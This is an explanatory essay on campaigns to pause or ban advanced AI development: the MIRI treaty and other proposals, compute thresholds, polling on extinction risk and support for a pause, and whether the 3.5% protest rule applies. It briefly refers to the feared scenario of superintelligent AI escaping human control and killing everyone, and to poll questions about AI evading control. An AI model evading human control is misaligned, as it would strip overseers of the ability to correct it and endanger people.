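# How much of the public would have to be persuaded to halt advanced AI development, and whether awareness is enough

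## What the campaigns want, and what it means to persuade the public

Since 2023, several organisations, mostly in Europe and North America, have campaigned to stop the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. They believe that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that nobody knows how to stop such a system from killing everyone. Some want a pause, which would stop the training of the most capable systems until stated conditions are met. Others want a ban with no end date. Here, "halt" means any pause or ban that actually stops the work.

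Only governments could force the whole industry to halt, and campaigners usually plan to influence governments by persuading the public. They disagree about how many people they need to persuade, and which people. Some of their critics doubt that public opinion has much influence over such a decision.

### What a halt would consist of

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly indicates how capable the model will be, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the electricity they use. Most proposals for a halt therefore set a threshold in FLOP.

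*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed proposals. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough to forbid repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was complete by early 2025. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) set its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁵, which is about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

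To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Under the MIRI plan, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility, and the coalition would track new chips as they left the factory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, points out that controlling chips would not be enough, because progress also comes from data and algorithms. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep building better models, so the agreement would also have to forbid some research. Research is harder to track than chips, and Scher and colleagues resort to interviews and whistleblowers.

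They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. The public campaigns hope to create that will.

### Why most advocates want it to be international

"Race dynamics" usually refers to the pressure on companies and states to keep developing AI because rivals would otherwise overtake them. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, joined a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026. He told the news agency AFP that OpenAI gets ahead if only Anthropic slows down, and China gets ahead if only the United States does (carried by the Greek site enikos.gr in *«Stop The AI Race»*). PauseAI's *Theory of Change* adds that the best model commands a far higher price than the second best, and that the leading country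 gains economic and strategic power. A politician who fully understood the danger might still refuse to slow down her own country's companies.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might buy a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses from 2025 and the gaps may have changed, but the argument depends only on the gaps being short. The campaign around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the strict view on its page *March to Stop Superintelligence* that a ban in one country is "not useful".

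Other campaigns are more open to one country pausing before the rest. PauseAI says individual countries, above all the United States, should pause now, though it doesn't expect any of them to keep it up alone for long. It also argues that the whole industry would stop if any one of three companies in the chip supply chain did. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

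Race dynamics make it harder to estimate how many people campaigns would have to persuade. Persuading Americans can at most change American policy. A treaty would also need China's agreement, and China has no national elections in which the ruling party could lose power.

### The organisations and their demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Fortune* reporter Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The group wants a worldwide pause until developers know how to build the most capable systems safely and under democratic control. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, asks for a global treaty as well as federal and state safeguards. It thinks it can be useful without winning the treaty, because it expects most of its good effect to come from making more moderate measures politically possible.

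Two former PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI uses civil disobedience and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The group removed both founders in 2025. The September 2025 version of its written proposal goes much further than the other campaigns' proposals. It would eventually cap training at 10¹² FLOP, an amount of computation an ordinary laptop can do in seconds, and would outlaw all AI-generated text and images.

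ControlAI focuses on legislators and says it has briefed more than 300 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It wants national laws and an international agreement that prohibit superintelligence. MIRI, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, asks for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit and PauseAI's largest funder, collects signatures from scientists and public figures as well as ordinary people. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from late 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work is safe and "strong public buy-in", so the public would also have a say in when the ban ends.

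The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, makes the mildest demand. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025) describes a "conditional" treaty. Signatories would have to stop development only when AI safety institutes, the bodies that test models for danger, judged the risk unacceptable.

These differences affect how much persuading each campaign has to do. A voter can back the Observatory's treaty if she thinks governments should be able to halt AI development. To back StopAI's ban for the reasons StopAI gives, she has to accept that nobody will ever be able to make AGI safe.

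### The turn to the public

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, the few people who worried about superintelligence did little to warn the public. They did safety research, took jobs at AI companies or advised governments, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) calls the "inside game". This was partly deliberate. Decades of films had made the subject seem slightly ridiculous, and raising it among serious people could hurt a person's standing. Some feared that an alarmed public would demand clumsy regulation and delay useful AI. Others thought that AI researchers would become secretive and stop cooperating with the people working on safety if they felt under attack.

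A minority disagreed, arguing that an informed public would pay for far more safety research and push governments to regulate. They added that regulation would be the only option left if the safety problem turned out to have no solution.

Events in 2023 helped the minority. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many people had now talked to one of these systems. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies, in an open letter, to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year hundreds of scientists and other prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the subject became harder to dismiss. PauseAI took its name from the March letter and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The writer Erik Hoel advised the field to copy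 climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

Advocates working directly with policymakers had meanwhile won results, but some did not last. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then moved to soften and delay it. Rules that advocates win quietly have few defenders when a government changes course, which is a fair argument for building public support, though a public movement might not have saved either measure.

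Some people still doubt the value of a mass movement. The researcher Anton Leicht argued in September 2025, as Transformer reported, that such a movement would fall for simplistic slogans, muddy the policy debate and tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, favours involving the public, but she thinks the most reasonable worry on the other side is that the issue might become polarised. PauseAI US shares that fear and points to the polarisation of climate change in American politics.

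### Six steps from hearing to law

Campaigners tend to describe two or three stages by which the public could bring about a halt. PauseAI lists public awareness, public support and then a feeling of responsibility among politicians. That leaves out several points where people may stop. These are easier to see if the process is divided into six steps: awareness, belief, support, salience, action and policy. Denise, an invented bookkeeper in Ohio, could stop at any of them.

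1. Awareness is knowing that, according to some experts, advanced AI threatens human survival, whether or not one believes it. Denise uses a chatbot at work and has heard that it may take her job. She has never heard that it may kill her.
2. Belief is thinking that the danger is real. Denise hears Yudkowsky on a podcast in the car and decides that he has seen too many films.
3. Support is agreeing, when asked, with a policy such as a pause. Denise has come round to the danger, but she tells a pollster that she is against a pause, because China would carry on regardless.
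4. Salience is how much the issue weighs with her against other issues, above all when she votes. Denise now says yes to the pollster. In November she votes on hospital bills.
5. Action is doing something that a politician or a company can notice, such as writing a letter, switching a vote or joining a march like the one that Pause AI UK held in London in November 2026, which Yeni Şafak described in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Denise would happily vote on the issue, but neither candidate has mentioned it and she does not know whom to write to.
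6. Policy is a government adopting a halt and enforcing it. Denise writes to her senator, he sponsors a bill, and the bill dies in committee. Or it passes, and the training moves abroad.

The losses compound from stage to stage. If half of the people at each stage went on to the next, about 3% of the population would reach action. If four in five went on, about a third would. These numbers are made up, but they show why a poll of how many people have heard of the danger is, by itself, a poor guide to how many will act.

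Not everyone takes the steps in order, either. Scher and colleagues note that people may support a halt without worrying about AI escaping human control, since it would also hold off mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems. Denise could back a pause to save her job without ever learning that anyone expects extinction, and so support it without awareness in the strict sense.

### Necessary and sufficient

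Mass awareness is necessary for a halt if no halt can happen without it. Suppose Denise's senator holds the deciding vote on a treaty and will vote for it only after 10,000 Ohioans write to him about extinction. People do not write about a danger they have never heard of, so mass awareness would then be necessary. It would not be necessary if the American and Chinese presidents could agree on a halt after a frightening intelligence briefing and tell the public afterwards.

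Mass awareness is sufficient if a halt follows once enough people are aware, with nothing else needed. It would be sufficient in a world where almost everyone who heard of the danger demanded a halt, and every government did what almost everyone demanded. In the real world, it is not sufficient if enough people stop where Denise stopped, or if governments ignore those who go further.

It could also help without being necessary or sufficient, just as a dry summer makes a forest fire much more likely without being either.

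The campaigns make different claims about the public's role. ControlAI (2026), in a report on its first year or so of briefing lawmakers, calls awareness "among both decision makers and the public" the "necessary first step". The claim about decision-makers is hard to dispute, since somebody in power has to know of a danger before acting on it, but the claim about the public is contested. ControlAI does not say that awareness is sufficient, and PauseAI counts a visible public mandate as only one of five conditions for a pause. Stop AI comes closest to claiming sufficiency, but for action rather than awareness. It wrote that with 3.5% of the population in peaceful protest, "we can stop AI development".

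## How many people already know of the danger and support a pause

Pollsters have measured the first three of the six steps (awareness, belief and support) many times, mostly in the United States, and their results can look contradictory. In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that 68% of likely voters backed a proposal to pause advanced AI. Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few Americans wanted to stop it. Both results could easily be right, because the pollsters asked different questions.

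### Who thinks of AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch nonprofit that proposes a conditional treaty, has repeatedly asked Americans to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts people as aware if they name AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they only say "technology". Otto, reporting for the Observatory, puts the share who are aware at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the survey published in early 2026.

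The Observatory recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For a random sample of that size, the usual 95% margin of error at 24% is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300), or about 5 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 19% and 29%. The rise from 15% to 24% is too big to put down to chance, but the rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, since two samples of 300 would often differ by three points even if nobody had changed their mind. Prolific's users are also not a random sample, because they sign up to answer questions online, and they may well have read more about AI than their neighbours.

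Otto calls this a "rough measurement method". Some respondents evidently didn't take the questions seriously, and others contradicted themselves. Otto puts little weight on the 24% alone but is more confident that awareness is rising. Otto still thinks a majority is unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction (as opposed to, say, job losses).

"Aware" is also an imprecise label, because respondents count only if they have heard of the danger and rank it among the top three. Someone who has read a book about AI and extinction, and thought it was nonsense, will probably list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead. The Observatory would count her as unaware. The 24% therefore probably underestimates how many people had heard the claim, and it partly measures belief.

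The 24% figure is also old. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and someone could follow this story without learning that anyone expected extinction. But it would be surprising if awareness were still as low as 24%.

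### Belief, once a pollster names the danger

Far more people express worry about AI when the question brings it up. In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without being prompted. In May, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and 54% said it would be a threat. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) also mentions a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which about six in ten saw a threat. Many people had probably never connected AI with extinction, but found the idea plausible once a pollster suggested it. That seems more likely than 40% of the country changing its mind in a few weeks.

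Prompted questions also give different results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Public First, a London firm polling for Politico, asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from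 AI likely.

These figures are more consistent than they seem. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but should not call extinction likely. On this reading, between a quarter and a third of Americans hold the belief in a strong form, and about as many again regard the danger as a real possibility.

Even so, more people worry about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of any other danger The Pulse of NH lists: hacking (73%), job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and economic inequality (54%). When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The campaigns for a halt mostly argue from the danger of autonomous AI, and a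 voter who cares about misuse by people may be content with rules on who can use AI and for what.

### Support for slowing or stopping in September 2026

Public First asked more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries whether AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because more advanced AI would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, as the Romanian news channel Digi24 reported, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted developers to continue. In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% wanted developers to continue and 22% didn't know.

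Digi24 also wrote that a majority wanted to suspend development, a generous description since the highest figure is 51%. The Greek version of the story, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), reports a plurality, which fits the figures better.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer. A CBS News/YouGov poll found that most people wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped completely. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down.

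The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked only about the current pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% found it too fast and 8% too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% found it about right. People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause, so these results are weaker evidence of support for one than they might appear.

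The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence specifically, which it defined for respondents as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of voters opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

The 68% comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It asked likely voters about the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and 25% were opposed. Data for Progress published the result the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of its polling before the alarm of that month. That alarm therefore can't explain why its figure for a pause is well above those from Politico and Quinnipiac, whose polls came later.

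### Why the figures run from "very few" to 68%

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. The best test is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of likely American voters by a think tank that favours regulation. It described a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban on local data centres fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the Institute changed the alternative but kept the ban's wording identical.

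The 21% may slightly understate support for the ban. The Institute described its standards as guardrails against extreme risks, including the risk of AI evading human control. A voter who believes the standards would prevent those risks has no reason to want a ban as well. Campaigners for a halt would reply that nobody knows how to write such standards, an objection the question didn't mention. Still, politicians will also promise that their standards work, so the campaigns will face the same comparison outside of polls.

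Respondents treat slowing, pausing and stopping AI as different policies. CBS News found that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop until safety could be evaluated, even though they too could have chosen to slow down. An end condition evidently makes stopping more attractive. It also makes the answer harder to interpret, because a respondent may imagine an evaluation that takes three weeks, when under PauseAI's conditions it could take decades.

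Support sometimes barely drops when a question mentions China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development meant to keep the country ahead of rivals like China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% preferred safe and responsible development, while 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. A 2025 Gallup survey, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 80% favoured keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

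Respondents to these questions could favor caution without accepting that it might hand the lead to China. Napolitan News Service (2026) came closer to testing that tradeoff in March, when it asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were unsure. Caution still won, but by 10 points instead of 50 or 60. A halt would go well beyond strict regulation, so it could well lose if a question attached the same risk to it.

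The hoped-for benefits of AI probably affect support for a pause in a similar way. Politico's question mentioned them, and 48% of its US respondents supported a pause, 20 points below the Data for Progress figure. CBS News also linked people's reluctance to stop AI to the race against China and the prospect of medical advances.

Polls are also subject to agreement bias, the tendency of people to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, especially on subjects they have thought little about. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Yet only 21% of the same respondents preferred a temporary ban to standards. The two policies are not identical, but they are close enough to make 82% a poor guide to how many people want a halt. An October 2025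 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, has a similar problem. Just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everybody answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both stopping and continuing slowly.

Polls on a bill are also harder to interpret because the pollster has to summarise it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause that would end once a new regulator had "established clear rules", and few people are against clear rules. The proposal also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who likes one and doubts the other still has to give a single answer. Common Dreams reported the result without the exact question, so we can't judge how much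 the description raised support. The 68% is best taken as the support a pause can get when someone presents it favourably and nobody argues against it, as the industry would in a real legislative fight.

Suppose Denise, the bookkeeper from Ohio, wants somebody competent to check powerful AI before companies release it, and would accept a pause if that were the only way to get that check. Without changing her mind, she would support the Sanders–Casar proposal when Data for Progress called, and Quinnipiac would record her as wanting to slow down. The AI Policy Institute would count her for the ban in one question and against it in the next.

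If many Americans resemble Denise, most of the public would accept a pause, about half prefer it to carrying on as before, and perhaps 20% to 30% prefer it to milder regulation. A government that imposed a pause would then not be defying public opinion, at least at first. But passing mandatory standards instead would satisfy most people who tell pollsters they support a pause.

### Party, age and country

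Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support a pause, but many Republicans support one too. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans were in favour. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. The gap between the parties was wider on two related questions. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and ABC found that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

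In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that developers should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. In September President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Perhaps the polarisation that PauseAI US fears has begun, although the survey questions differ so much that their wording could easily explain the change in the gap between the parties. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trust neither party to handle AI well, and the rest divided almost evenly, so neither party has a clear lead on the issue so far.

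In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in 10 Democrats took one side and 6 in 10 Republicans took the other. Most of the campaigns want a treaty for an international halt, so this division may hurt them more than the one over the pause itself.

Outside the United States, Politico found less difference between parties. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, while nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if that meant taking risks. But Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which draws on a survey of nine countries, concludes that Europeans want rules rather than bans.

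Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that fear of AI will fade. In every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expects that experience with it will eventually outweigh the scary stories. Two polls suggest otherwise. In the December Fox poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, but they were also more likely to want a slower pace. ABC found that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern, with concern rising from 41% among the youngest voters to 73% among the oldest. ABC's figures probably deserve more trust, because it used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which recruits people at random, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that anybody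 can join.

### Which steps the polls cover

| Pollster | Reported by | Fieldwork (2026) | Respondents | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Otto | Published early in the year | 300 US adults | Awareness, mixed with belief |
| The Argument | Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 US registered voters | Belief, salience |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 US likely voters (±4.2 points) | Support |
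| Data for Progress | Common Dreams | Published 9 September | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Support |
| Public First for Politico | The Blaze, Digi24 | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, and over 2,000 in each of five other countries | Belief, support |
| YouGov for CBS News | CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults (±2.5) | Belief, support |
| Ipsos for Reuters | The Straits Times | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults | Awareness of the calls for a slowdown, support for slowing |
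| AP-NORC Center | Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults (±2.9) | Opinion of the pace, which falls short of support |
| Bryson Gillette | Mousicos | Late September | 1,000 US registered voters | Support |
| Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Belief, support |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | The Pulse of NH | Published in October | US adults | Belief |

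Only The Argument's poll measures how AI ranks among voters' concerns, and the result is bleak for the campaigns. Just 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) left it off their list. Only about 2% of voters, some 60 of the 3,008 polled, both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. But voters could list only two issues, and a person can care a good deal about a third. The poll also came three months before the alarm of September.

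None of the pollsters in the table asked whether respondents had written to a politician or joined a march, or checked whether they later did. They also didn't ask whether people would still support a halt after a year of it, if their own employer was complaining about the cost and China seemed to be catching up. All the respondents live in North America or Western Europe, so the polls don't measure opinion in China.

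## How many people would be enough: the proposed numbers and where they come from

About half of Americans prefer a pause to carrying on as before, but polls can't show whether half is enough. Campaigners and researchers have proposed numbers from about thirty people to nearly eighty million, none of them derived from a campaign that stopped a technology. The numbers vary so widely because each comes from counting something different: the crowd in the capital before a dictator fell, the players in an online game, the votes in a close district, or the comments under a politician's post.

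### The 3.5% rule

The best-known number comes from the 3.5% rule, the observation that governments have rarely withstood a movement in which at least 3.5% of the population actively participated at its peak. Stop AI adopted this figure as a target. According to The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the group hoped to rally 3.5% of the US population.

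The figure goes back to Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, two political scientists who compiled a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Every campaign had a very large goal, such as bringing down a government or winning independence for a territory. According to an overview in the Commons Library, an online library for campaigners, a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved all of its stated goals within a year of its peak and did so through its own actions. Just over half of the nonviolent campaigns met this standard, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

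In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested that 5% of a population could topple a government. Chenoweth went back to the data to check this claim and found that every campaign that brought at least 3.5% of the population to a peak event had succeeded. Chenoweth presented the result in a 2013 TEDx talk, and climate activists later adopted it.

The 3.5% is the share of the population at a single event, usually the largest demonstration. Chenoweth didn't add up attendance over a whole campaign or count sympathisers who stayed at home. Those sympathisers probably far outnumbered the marchers, but nobody can say how many there were without thorough opinion polling. The crowds that brought down governments probably had the support of much of the country, so some campaigners are wrong to read the rule as permission to ignore the other 96.5% of the population,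 a reading that The New World's *The "3.5% rule" needs protesting* describes as tempting.

The United States has about 340 million people, so 3.5% of its population is about 11.9 million. For the United Kingdom, with about 69 million people, it is about 2.4 million. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, and reaching 3.5% of the UK population would take about 8,000 times as many. Even the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025, which drew nearly 7 million people across the United States, reached only about 2% of the population.

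### Why 3.5% guarantees nothing

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns that the figure describes past movements and may not be a guide for future ones. Large turnout is associated with success, but most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%, so reaching it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, since Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak.

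The crowd may also be partly a sign of other strengths. Chenoweth notes that movements that got 3.5% of a country onto the streets often had momentum, organisation and good leadership first. A movement that drew the same crowd without those strengths might be less likely to succeed. The movements in the data had never heard of the rule, and most had to build their numbers without the internet, which took a lot of organising. The Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's warning that "no one knows whether the rule will hold" once movements deliberately aim for the threshold.

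"Every campaign succeeded" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because few campaigns have ever been that large. If there had been fifteen, each with an 82% chance of success, all fifteen would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The cases weren't independent, either. Chenoweth's list includes the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states, the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia and the fall of communism in Albania, which all happened as Soviet power was collapsing. That collapse may explain their success as well as the size of the crowds does. The political scientist Alexei Anisin has argued that the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it was.

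The New World cites Hong Kong and Belarus as later counterexamples, but both are weaker than the magazine suggests. Its figure of two million protesters in Hong Kong is the organisers' claim for a march in June 2019. The police counted 338,000, which was still over 4% of the population. The magazine also wrongly says the protesters achieved none of their aims. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests, though it refused the larger demands and later crushed the movement. The magazine gives a turnout of 10% or more for Belarus in 2020. Most press estimates of the biggest marches in Minsk were between 100,000 and 200,000, or around 2% of the country's population, so Belarus may never have had enough protesters to test the rule.

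Mass movements now succeed less often. The Ash Center at Harvard, home to Chenoweth's research group, says that those demanding democracy have failed about 90% of the time since 2010.

### From toppling a government to passing a law

A more basic problem is that Stop AI wants a law, while the data come from campaigns that wanted a revolution. The climate group Extinction Rebellion also applied these data to a campaign for policy change. Matthews (2020), a member of the group, argues in *Social Movements and the Misuse of Research* that data drawn mainly from the overthrow of autocrats don't apply to policy change in liberal democracies, and that relying on them led Extinction Rebellion away from strategies that might have worked better. Chenoweth has also warned that the rule may not hold for reform movements.

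Stop AI seems to have noticed the gap. Its written proposal describes the rule as a finding about tyrannical governments, then argues that the US government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. Even if that accusation is true, it probably doesn't help, because the rule depends on how autocracies fall. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials who will obey. When several percent of the population fills the streets, soldiers may see relatives in the crowd and refuse to shoot, and officials may start planning for the next government. An American president facing 12 million marchers over AI would still have an obedient army and a fixed term of office. The marchers would want Congress to pass a bill, not to take away either of those, and engineers could keep training models until it passed.

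On the other hand, a campaign for a law asks for much less than a revolution does, and citizens of a democracy can punish politicians by voting. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and Trump won the popular vote by about 2.3 million. Twelve million people, or about 3.5% of Americans, could decide almost any national election if they cared enough about AI to vote on it. So a campaign might need far less than 3.5%, though the history of revolutions is a poor guide to whether the real number is higher or lower.

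Stop AI doesn't use the 3.5% figure consistently. In the same proposal, it claims that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies and data centres. It also credits the British group Just Stop Oil with ending new oil and gas licences with far less than 1% of the population. Stop AI plans to reach 3.5% in the United States first, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments won't listen. In China, where the police routinely detain protesters, 3.5% would be about 49 million people. By February 2026, UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) was quoting a vaguer line from the group's website, about what happens when "a large enough group of people" cooperates.

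### Critical mass

Other campaigners speak of a "critical mass", the share of a group beyond which a change spreads on its own. In an online discussion of the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, one supporter wanted to mobilise "a critical mass" of the majority already opposed to superintelligence, but gave no number.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why there may be no general number. He assumed that each person in a crowd will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and he called that number the person's threshold. In a crowd of 100, suppose one person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and the rest have thresholds of 2, 3 and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, which brings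 in the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot keeps growing this way until all 100 have joined.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the crowd is almost identical, but there is no riot. The first person breaks a window, and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

The same thing can happen when thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose the thresholds in the square average 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 12, the riot stops at about four people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins.

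The organisers of a campaign that draws 300 people can't tell from the turnout whether it is far from becoming a mass movement or only a few people short. Polls don't help, because pollsters don't ask respondents how many others would have to march before they did. Denise might go to a protest if five women from her office committed to going first. If each of those five is waiting for four others to commit, none of them will go, even though a pollster would count all six as supporters.

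People also need to know whether others are willing to act, but more information doesn't always help. In a formal model of revolts by Jackson (2016), a population may manage to revolt if its members know either very little or a lot about each other's wishes. But if each person learns about only a few others, the only stable outcome can be that everyone stays home. Protests are important in the model because turning up takes effort and so shows who is serious. A social media post takes almost no effort and may not show much.

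In a dictatorship, a crowd can also reveal opinions that people had been hiding. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025), Chenoweth describes how this worked in Eastern Europe in 1989. People looked out of their windows at hundreds of thousands of protesters and realised that the regime was weak and that others thought so too, and the regime fell within days. Krugman replies that Americans would learn much less from a crowd, since they already know how many people dislike their government. Similarly, anyone who reads the polls already knows that many Americans would support a pause on AI, so a large march would mainly show how much the marchers cared.

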